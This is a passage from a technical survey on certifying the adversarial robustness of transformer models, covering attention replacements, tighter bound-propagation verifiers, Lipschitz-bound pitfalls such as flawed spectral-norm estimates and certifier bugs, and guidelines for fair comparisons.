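In the second expression, the sum in parentheses is the same matrix for every query, so a program computes it once and multiplies it by each query. The number of multiplications is then proportional to Ld² instead of L²d. It grows linearly with the sequence length, which is why the method is called linear attention. For 8,192 tokens and a head of width 64, this takes 128 times fewer multiplications.

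The output is cubic rather than linear in the tokens, however, because it sums products of queries, keys and values, each of which is linear in the tokens. Doubling every token therefore multiplies the output by eight. If tokens are single numbers and all weights are 1, then oᵢ = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ², whose derivative with respect to xᵢ is Σⱼ xⱼ² + 2xᵢ². This derivative grows with the square of the tokens, so there is no global Lipschitz constant.

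The other replacements have the same problem when the scores are dot products. The next table gives the derivative of the zero token's output with respect to the zero token itself, using the same three tokens, 0, s and −s, that show why softmax attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

| Attention | s = 10 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 67 | 6,667 |
| Sparsemax | 200 | 20,000 |
| ReLU, divided by length | 33 | 3,333 |
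| Linear, divided by length | 67 | 6,667 |

All four grow with s², so none of the replacements gives dot-product attention a finite Lipschitz constant.

Simple linear attention is the most convenient of the three to encode exactly. It needs two layers of quadratic equations, one for the scores and one for the weighted sum. It needs no switches, whereas ReLU attention would need 200 in the lane-departure model. The quadratic equations can still make the problem hard to solve.

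Removing softmax eliminates several relaxations from bound propagation but can loosen the last one, which bounds the product of an attention weight and a value. The planes that bound this product lie farther apart when its factors vary more. A softmax weight varies by at most 1, so if the value varies by 2, the gap between the planes at the center is at most 1. In linear attention without division by the sequence length, the weight varies as much as the score. If the score varies by 5 and the value still varies by 2, the gap is 5.

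A second version of linear attention restores weights that sum to one. It applies a function φ with non-negative outputs to queries and keys and computes

oᵢ = Σⱼ (φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ / Σⱼ φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ).

The output again stays within the range of the values, and a program can still compute the sums over j once for all queries. But the division returns, and its denominator depends on all tokens, as in softmax. If φ can be zero, as with ReLU, the denominator can also be zero, and the reciprocal then has no finite bound. To prevent this, a designer would have to choose a φ that stays above some positive number. The exact encoding requires φ to be piecewise linear or quadratic, and it needs one more quadratic equation for each output component.

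Wortsman and colleagues found that entirely removing the nonlinearity from attention reduced accuracy in their vision transformers. This counts against the simplest version of linear attention, which is also the easiest to encode. The result does not apply to the version with φ and a denominator. It also dates from 2023 and concerns image classification, so it does not settle how more recent linear-attention language models compare with softmax.

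### Evidence that the replacements help certification

The best test would be to train the same model on the same task with softmax and with each replacement, then run one verifier on all of them at the same radius. Liao and colleagues came closest for sparsemax, but they compared it with softmax only on accuracy, and compared its robustness with that of feed-forward networks. They showed that a small sparsemax transformer can be verified exactly, but not how many more inputs a verifier can certify with sparsemax than with softmax.

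*Towards Verifiable Transformers* found that sparsemax was not enough to make verification tractable at GPT-2 scale. With 768-component vectors, multiplying queries by keys and attention weights by values made direct encodings intractable. To verify a circuit that chooses the correct closing quotation mark, the researcher made a much larger change to the model, replacing the learned scores of two attention heads with fixed rules based on token identities and positions. The final circuit needed only one of these heads. That head's attention weights are constants for any given prompt, which eliminates both kinds of product. The verifier then checked all 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds.

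The argument that ReLU and linear attention are easier to certify rests on the form of their operations, because Wortsman and colleagues measured accuracy but did not attempt certification. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) offers a way to test part of this argument. It constructs networks and inputs that are provably robust, so if a verifier fails to certify one of them, its bounds are too loose.

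The collection includes both softmax attention and linear attention with a denominator. For linear attention, each query is given a dominant key. If that key's weight before normalization is at least ρ times the sum of all the other weights, it receives at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the attention, or 90% for ρ = 9. Limiting how far the output can drift then guarantees the prediction. These instances can be used to test how well a verifier handles each operation. Because they are built to be robust, they can't be used to measure how much verified accuracy a trained model would gain from replacing softmax with linear attention.

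## Keeping softmax and tightening the verifier instead

Instead of replacing softmax, researchers can keep it and tighten the verifier's bounds. Tighter bounds don't reduce the model's accuracy, and they apply to models that are already trained. They may make architectural changes unnecessary, but that depends partly on the normalization in the models tested.

### The exact minimum over score intervals

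When bound propagation reaches a softmax, the verifier usually has an interval for each score in the row. Working backward from the output, it also has a coefficient for each token, which gives the change in the final margin per unit of attention on that token. It then needs the smallest possible value of

c₁p₁ + … + cₙpₙ, where p = softmax(s) and each score sⱼ lies in its own interval.

Earlier verifiers replace softmax with simpler functions before minimizing the softmax-weighted sum, while *Vertex-Softmax* minimizes the sum exactly. If all scores but one are fixed and y is the exponential of the remaining score, the sum is (cy + A)/(y + D), where c is that token's coefficient and A and D collect the other terms. Its derivative, (cD − A)/(y + D)², has the same sign for every y, so the sum is smallest at one end of the score's interval. Applying this to each score in turn shows that the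 minimum lies at a corner, where every score is at one end of its interval.

The verifier has to check only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ corners. The sum is a weighted average of the coefficients, so raising a token's score pulls the average toward that token's coefficient. The sum is therefore smallest when the tokens with the smallest coefficients have their highest scores and the others have their lowest. After sorting the tokens by coefficient, the verifier only has to find where to switch from high scores to low ones.

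Suppose three tokens have scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, each score can move by 0.5, and the tokens' coefficients are 2, −1 and 0. In increasing order of coefficient, the tokens are the second, the third and the first.

| Tokens at their highest score | Scores | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.1, −1.0 | 0.702 |
| Second | 0.5, 1.1, −1.0 | 0.058 |
| Second and third | 0.5, 1.1, 0.0 | 0.052 |
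| All | 1.5, 1.1, 0.0 | 0.702 |

The exact minimum is 0.052. A verifier that bounds each weight separately combines the smallest first weight, 0.292, with the largest second weight, 0.598, and gets a lower bound of −0.015. These two values can't occur together, because the first weight is smallest only when the third score is at its highest, and the second weight is largest only when that score is at its lowest.

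The value vectors usually vary too, so the verifier uses a lower bound for each coefficient, which is valid because attention weights are never negative. No method that uses only the coefficients and the score intervals can prove a tighter bound. That would require information the intervals discard, such as the fact that two scores always rise together.

### Results on one-block image models

The researchers first compared their method with softmax bounds that Wei and colleagues published in 2023, using randomly generated attention problems with 4 to 128 tokens. The exact minimum narrowed the average gap between the proven bound and the best attack by 13% to 20%. Most of the gap therefore came from other parts of the proof or from attacks that missed the worst case.

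They then added the method to CROWN, a widely used form of linear bound propagation, and tested it on small image classifiers. The radius in the next table is the largest change to any pixel, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The rows for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, give the share of correctly classified images that each verifier certified. The other rows give verified accuracy.

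| Data and model | Radius | CROWN | With the exact softmax minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| MNIST, ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, full block | 0.01 | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, full block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in gray, full block | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

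The gains are largest when the model is little more than one attention layer. The full-block models add a residual connection and a feed-forward layer, which need their own relaxations. These models have one block of width 32 with four heads, and their clean accuracy is only 70.8% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 34.6% on CIFAR-10.

Sorting and checking the corners takes about 0.0002 seconds per image. Computing the intervals and coefficients takes much longer, so certifying a full-block MNIST model took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN alone.

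Alpha-CROWN, a stronger baseline, uses gradient descent to adjust the slopes of the linear bounds for each input. On an attention block with four tokens and width 32, the new method certified 12 of 24 test problems in about 0.04 seconds each, while alpha-CROWN certified 6 in 1.8 seconds each. On a block with a residual connection, alpha-CROWN certified 41.0% at radius 0.03 and the new method certified 33.7%, but at radius 0.05 alpha-CROWN certified 6.7% and the new method 16.3%.

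None of these models contains layer normalization, so the results don't show how the method would perform after a loose bound on a variance division has widened the score intervals.

### Blending the planes for a product

Liu and colleagues tighten the bounds on the products in attention. Each product has two valid lower planes, L₁ and L₂, and the larger of the two at each point is a tighter bound than either alone. Because this larger value is not linear, Liu and colleagues rewrite it as

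max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁).

For any α between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is at least αx. Replacing the ReLU with the line αx gives a new valid lower plane, (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂. The same method blends the two upper planes.

For example, let a query component be q = 2 + t and a key component be k = 0.5 + 0.5t + u, with t and u between −1 and 1. The ranges are the same as in the earlier example, 1 to 3 for q and −1 to 2 for k. Substituting q and k into the two lower planes gives

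L₁ = −0.5 − 0.5t + u and L₂ = −0.5 + 3.5t + 3u,

whose minimum values are −2 and −7. With α = 1/8, the terms in t cancel and the blend is −0.5 + 1.25u, with a minimum of −1.75. The true minimum of the product is −1.125.

Liu and colleagues choose α in two ways. The faster method is a rule that selects one of the two original planes, depending on whether L₂ − L₁ can rise further above zero or fall further below it. Their printed formulas compute the range of L₂ − L₁ from separate intervals for q and k. This always makes the two distances equal (6 in the example), so the rule gives no basis for choosing between the planes. An implementation therefore has to compute the range from linear bounds. The slower method adjusts every α by gradient descent until the proven margin is positive or the search reaches its step limit.

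They tested both versions on sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a four-layer language model, with 140 verification tasks per model. The baseline was the 2020 verifier of Shi and colleagues, which always uses the same plane. With one layer, the certified radii were close to the baseline's. With six layers, they were up to 1.8 times as large with the rule and up to 3.6 times as large with gradient descent. For TinyBERT, they were up to about 2.7 times as large. Typical gains were smaller. The rule sometimes did worse than the baseline, while gradient descent did worse on only one task.

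For the six-layer model trained on film reviews, finding one certified radius took 11 seconds with the baseline, 13 with the rule and 974 with gradient descent. Across all models, gradient descent took 34 to 97 times as long as the baseline.

A smaller test combined the blended planes with the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues. For a three-layer model at a fixed radius, the softmax bounds improved the proven margin by 1.2% on average, the blended planes by 0.5% and both together by 1.6%. The two methods therefore complement each other, but the gains were small.

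The sentiment classifiers use mean-only normalization, so these gains are for models that had already been modified. Liu and colleagues don't say which normalization their TinyBERT models use.

The comparison also omits a closer competitor, *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which had already blended the two planes with an equivalent formula and optimized the blend for each input. The factor of 3.6 therefore measures progress since 2020 rather than an advantage over the best available verifier.

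### Splitting the proof into cases

Branch-and-bound divides a proof that fails into smaller ones. The verifier picks an intermediate value, splits its range in two and computes new bounds for each half. If both halves give a positive margin, the original proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier splits again, until it succeeds or reaches a time limit.

Splitting an operation's input range into smaller ranges tightens the relaxation on each one, and a ReLU split at zero is linear on each side. Earlier verifiers mostly split only ReLUs. Shi, Jin and colleagues extended the method to products, quotients, exponentials and other operations in a program called GenBaB, which looks up good split points in a table. The table takes about 12 minutes to compute for a vision transformer and can then be reused for every image.

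They tested GenBaB on vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples. Every pixel value could change by up to 1/255, and the time limit was 300 seconds per image. They removed images that plain CROWN could certify and images whose classification an attack could change, so the next table covers only the harder cases.

| Layers and heads | Images tested | DeepT | Optimized bounds, no splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
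|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Splitting raises the number of verified images from 22 to 242 out of 300. Splitting only the ReLUs verifies 235, so nearly all of the gain comes from the feed-forward layers rather than attention. This is a reason to use ReLU rather than GELU in a transformer intended for certification, although the experiment did not compare the two.

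It is less clear which normalization these models use. Shi, Jin and colleagues list squares and square roots among the models' operations, which suggests that the models divide by a term computed from the variance, since batch normalization needs neither squares nor square roots after training. But *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that the same team replaced layer normalization with batch normalization in a vision-transformer benchmark based on this work. The team kept the benchmark's two models narrow and only two and three layers deep because vision transformers are hard to verify. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the benchmark still uses batch normalization. So even specialists in verification changed the normalization when they wanted a transformer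 that other teams' verifiers could handle.

### Bounding a whole attention head at once

Bound propagation treats each operation separately and adds up their worst cases, even if no single input produces all of them. Ataei instead bounds a whole attention head with one optimization problem. The problem has a variable for each product of two varying quantities, and constraints that keep these variables consistent with one another. This formulation links the tokens a head attends to with the values it reads from them.

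This bound's error shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius. Halving the radius cuts the error to about a quarter but only roughly halves how far the head's output can move, so the bound is nearly exact for small radii. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the bound was tighter than both CROWN and alpha-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

GPT-2 small is much larger than the other models in these tests, but each certificate covers only one attention head, and only perturbations to tokens that have already passed through layer normalization. A certificate for changes to the input would also need bounds on that normalization and on all the other layers.

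### Choosing between a better verifier and a changed model

| Method | Largest model tested | Normalization in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Exact softmax minimum | One block, width 32 | None |
| Blended planes | Six layers, width 512 | Mean-only; not stated for TinyBERT |
| Branch-and-bound | Two layers, six heads | Probably standard; batch normalization in the competition models |
| Joint bound on a head | Single heads of GPT-2 small | Standard, but outside the certificate |

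Someone who must certify an existing model unchanged can only improve the verifier, because a certificate for a fine-tuned copy doesn't apply to the original. For a model with one or two layers, branch-and-bound is the best method to try first. For a deep model with standard layer normalization, these results give little reason to expect a useful certificate.

If fine-tuning is possible, removing the variance division inside the blocks should come before any work on the verifier. In the one-layer Yelp models, this tightened the proofs by a factor of about 370, compared with at most 3.6 for blended planes. It also reduces accuracy only slightly, and the better verifiers still work afterward.

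The case for replacing softmax is weaker if the proof uses bound propagation. A verifier can now find the exact minimum over the score intervals without retraining the model. Much of the remaining looseness in the bounds comes from the products and the feed-forward layers, which replacing softmax doesn't change. Sparsemax is still useful for exact encoding, which isn't possible with softmax.

At 300 seconds per image, certifying 10,000 images could take up to 35 days on one machine. That may be acceptable for a single audit but not for a system that must certify each prediction as it makes it. A global Lipschitz bound is more practical for such a system, but the model must be designed and trained for it.

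## Checking a claimed certificate and its accuracy cost

A claim that a certified transformer loses little accuracy can fail because the bound is wrong, the baseline is weak, the certificate covers input changes that don't matter in practice, or the result rests on only a few inputs. The bound is worth checking first, because the other figures are meaningless if it is wrong.

### Estimates of the spectral norm

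A global Lipschitz bound needs the spectral norm of every weight matrix, which programs usually estimate by power iteration. For a matrix M, the program starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, and takes ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ as its estimate. No vector gives a ratio above the spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. The margin rule divides by the bound K, so an estimate that is too low makes the certified radius too large.

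For example, a linear classifier whose 2 × 2 weight matrix has 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a spectral norm of 3. The input (1, 2) gets scores of 3 and 2, so its margin is 1. The scores tie at (0.7, 2.1), which is 0.316 away, so any certified radius above 0.316 is false. The table compares Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above, with power iteration started at (0.01, 1), which is almost perpendicular to the direction that the matrix stretches most.

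| Steps | Power iteration | Resulting radius | Gram iteration | Resulting radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.707 | 3.162 | 0.224 |
| 1 | 1.032 | 0.685 | 3.009 | 0.235 |
| 2 | 2.042 | 0.346 | 3.000 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 2.975 | 0.238 | 3.000 | 0.236 |

With two or fewer steps of power iteration, the certificate is false. Waiting until the estimate settles usually helps, but it doesn't guarantee a correct estimate. From (0.0001, 1), the first step changes the estimate by only 0.000003, so a program with a tolerance of 0.00001 would stop and return 1 instead of 3. A random start is seldom that close to the wrong direction. Stopping too early is more likely, and small errors multiply across layers. If a program underestimates each of 24 matrices by 5%, the certified radius comes out 3.4 times too large.

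To save time, training code often runs only a few steps of power iteration per update. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced GloRo, describes trying between 1 and 10 steps during training, then running power iteration to a tolerance of 0.00001 before computing verified accuracy. A reader should look for that final run. The same applies to CertViT and LipShiFT, which also use power iteration.

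Gram iteration computes an upper bound on the spectral norm of a matrix M by replacing M with MᵀM n times and taking the 2ⁿ-th root of the result's Frobenius norm. The bound holds because each replacement squares the spectral norm, which the root undoes, and the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, used this method to build a certifier for simple ReLU networks and proved with a program verifier that the code meets its specification. On CIFAR-10 it gave a verified accuracy of 35.95%, compared with 36.17% for GloRo's code on the same model, so the safe bound lowered verified accuracy very little. Computing the bound took 19 hours, largely because the program uses exact fractions, but this is needed only once per model.

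### Bugs and rounding errors

Tobler and colleagues also found exploitable flaws in GloRo's published code. They took an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits with 98.45% clean accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged. But the code added a small constant to a vector's length before dividing by it, which made its estimates far too low for layers with small weights. It reported a verified accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the code had certified all 8,682.

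If a model without robust training has verified accuracy almost equal to its clean accuracy at a large radius, that is a warning sign. Rescaling two neighboring layers without changing the network's output is a useful test of any certifier for ReLU networks, because the bound should barely change.

Another bug made the code certify an input at every radius if its scores were all equal. Such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary, so its certified radius should be zero.

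Rounding caused another failure. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, near the lower limit of ordinary 32-bit numbers, the code computed a Lipschitz bound of exactly 0 and certified everything. Trained networks rarely have such weights, but someone who publishes a model with a robustness claim could choose them deliberately.

Rounding can break certificates for ordinary models too. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) presents an attack that uses rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii. It worked on linear models, whose certificates are exact in theory, and on a neural network certified by a prominent verifier. In the easier version of the attack, only the computed size of the perturbation had to fall within the certified radius. The attack still succeeded, though less often, when the true size had to fall within it. The paper proposes a defense based on interval arithmetic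 that rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

Low-precision arithmetic makes rounding errors larger. Brau and colleagues point out that because LipNeXt uses reduced precision, the validity of its constant depends on the arithmetic of its whole pipeline. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighboring numbers between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart. Rounding the two highest scores can therefore change the margin by 0.03, while certification at 36/255 with K = 1 requires a margin of only 0.2. Rounding in earlier layers adds to the error. Even the proof for Tobler and colleagues' certifier doesn't cover these errors, because it assumes the network computes with exact real numbers.

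Two tests can expose many of these errors without reading the code. One is to attack the certified inputs, since a single success within the certified radius disproves the certificate. The other is to search for the network's steepest slope by gradient ascent, as Luo and colleagues did to check their constants for activation functions. A slope above the claimed K proves the bound is false. Even if neither test finds a violation, the bound may still be wrong.

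### LipShiFT's dropout correction

During training, dropout sets each component to zero with probability p. To compensate, Menon and colleagues multiply LipShiFT's Lipschitz bound by 1 − p at inference. Whether that is valid depends on what the deployed network computes.

In the original form of dropout, the finished network multiplies the affected components by 1 − p, so the factor is part of the function. PyTorch, the library LipShiFT uses, instead divides the surviving components by 1 − p during training and leaves all components unchanged at inference. With p = 0.6, a component of 1 becomes 0 or 2.5 during training and stays 1 in the finished network. The dropout layer therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1 at inference, and multiplying the bound by 0.4 is unjustified. Dropout may well lead to smaller weights, but the spectral norms of the trained matrices already include that effect.

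If LipShiFT uses PyTorch's standard dropout, its certified radii are too large by a factor of 1/(1 − p). Certificates at 36/255 would hold only up to 32/255 for p = 0.1 and up to 14/255 for p = 0.6. In the ablation, the highest dropout rate tested, 0.6, gave the lowest clean accuracy and the highest verified accuracy, as one would expect from such an error. Menon and colleagues attribute the higher verified accuracy to the correction.

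Accuracy under AutoAttack was higher than verified accuracy, as it should be, but this doesn't prove that the bound is valid. A bound can be too small, and AutoAttack can miss this. Recomputing verified accuracy without the factor would fix the problem.

### A smoothing constant of zero

LipsFormer's cosine attention divides each query u by √(‖u‖² + ε), and its proven Lipschitz bound contains 1/√ε. Newhouse and colleagues report that LipsFormer's official code sets ε to zero when it normalizes queries and keys, and they say this may make Lipschitz bounds impossible.

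With ε = 0, the normalization maps u and −u to opposite unit vectors, which are 2 apart no matter how short u is. If u has length 0.001, the inputs are 0.002 apart, so the normalization magnifies their distance 1,000 times. If u has length 0.000001, the factor is a million. The normalization therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, and it is undefined at u = 0.

The whole network could still have a finite bound if its queries and keys never came close to zero. A proven minimum length ρ for them would limit the factor to 1/ρ, but LipsFormer's design doesn't guarantee one. An easy way to find this kind of mismatch between paper and code is to put the code's constants into the paper's formula, which in this case gives infinity.

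### Rules for a fair comparison

We can attribute a result to an architectural change only if the compared models have the same training data, size, loss function and tuning effort. Extra data alone can explain large differences. Brau and colleagues cite gains of up to 8 points in verified accuracy from generated images, and a study of CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5%.

The loss function's settings trade clean accuracy against verified accuracy. For example, raising the temperature in one loss that Brau and colleagues describe improves verified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. If an architecture gains on one measure and loses on the other, the loss settings alone may therefore explain the difference. Results for each model at several settings would show whether one is better across the range.

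Newhouse and colleagues used this approach to compare ways of limiting weights. They trained 1,600 small image classifiers and 800 small transformers, and plotted the lowest loss for each range of Lipschitz bounds. Such a plot shows only the best runs, so the comparison is fair only if each method gets a similar number of attempts.

Unequal tuning is harder to spot. Typical signs are baseline figures copied from older papers, or a rerun of a baseline that scores well below its published result, as in the CertViT paper's run of GloRo. Even careful researchers can't try every combination of settings. The GloRo paper describes tuning them one after another and acknowledges that better combinations may exist.

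The comparison should also include the unmodified model's clean accuracy and its certified result from the same verifier, to show how much the change reduced accuracy and how much it improved certification. Menon and colleagues' main comparison omits ShiftViT, the model they modified, so it doesn't show how much their changes reduced accuracy. The normalization ablation by Shi and colleagues includes both figures for the standard model, although its radii need rescaling before they can be compared.

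A large accuracy loss can look small against a weak baseline. The next table gives Menon and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, at radius 36/255. LipShiFT and CHORD LiResNet were both trained using generated images.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CertViT | 46.2% | 9.1% |
| LipShiFT | 44.5% | 35.8% |
| CHORD LiResNet | 62.1% | 50.1% |

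LipShiFT's clean accuracy is 1.7 points lower than CertViT's, but its verified accuracy is almost 27 points higher. Compared with CHORD LiResNet, its clean accuracy is 17.6 points lower and its verified accuracy 14.3 points lower. The first comparison supports the claim that LipShiFT beats an earlier certified transformer, but not the claim that certification reduces accuracy only slightly, because a better certified model already existed. The comparison should also include the best ordinary classifier without a certificate, since that is what a user would give up.

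The choice of baseline matters just as much for language models. Newhouse and colleagues trained a model with a bound of 10 that was 18 points less accurate than the speedrun baseline, but only 1.5 points less accurate than their AdamW version of LipsFormer.

### Norm, radius and input space

A certified radius means little unless the norm is also given. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and changing each one by 8/255, a common attack setting, moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. That is about 12 times a Euclidean radius of 36/255, even though 36/255 is a larger number than 8/255.

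The meaning of a radius also depends on how the input is scaled. Many programs divide pixel values by their standard deviation before passing them to the model. If that standard deviation is 0.25, a radius of 0.141 after the division corresponds to only 0.035 (9/255) in the original pixel values.

A certificate for text should cover changes that someone could make. Shi and colleagues certify a ball around the embeddings of one or two words, so their certificate doesn't cover inserting or deleting a word. Allowing a second word to change lowered the average certified radius from 0.483 to 0.290 in the one-layer Yelp model and from 0.072 to 0.035 in the three-layer model, even though the two-word test used shorter sentences. Brau and colleagues describe an alternative by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who bound a text classifier's sensitivity to edits of the input and so certify a radius measured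 in edits, which is much easier to interpret than a distance between embeddings.

Certificates that start inside the network, such as those for single attention heads of GPT-2, don't cover changes to the input.

### The number of certified inputs

In their main experiment, Shi and colleagues average certified radii across ten correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 words. Ten sentences are enough to show that interval bounds are far looser than linear bounds, because the average radii differ by a factor of more than a hundred in every setting, but too few to rank two methods whose radii differ by a few percent. Each sentence has many positions to perturb, but positions in the same sentence are not independent samples.

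Small samples are just as weak as evidence for the share of inputs a verifier can certify. If it certifies all ten inputs in a random sample, the true share could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. With 100 successes out of 100, that lower limit rises to 97%. A Lipschitz certificate takes little enough compute to check on the whole test set, so reporting one for only a small sample needs an explanation.

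Averages over short, correctly classified sentences give no information about long ones and can't replace verified accuracy. Inputs on which the verifier ran out of time must count as uncertified.

Averaging the certified radius over word positions can also overstate robustness, because an attacker who can choose which word to change would choose the weakest one. In the three-layer Yelp model, the average radius was 0.072 across all positions but 0.042 for the weakest word in each sentence.

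### The checks in brief

- Recompute every spectral norm with a method that bounds it from above.
- Put the constants from the code into the paper's formula, and remove any factor that the deployed network doesn't apply.
- Check the numerical precision, then attack the certified inputs.
- Compare models with the same data, size, loss and tuning effort.
- Look for the unmodified model's clean accuracy and certified result, and for the best model available.
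- Find the norm, the radius and the space in which the perturbation acts.
- Count the certified inputs and find out how the researchers chose them.
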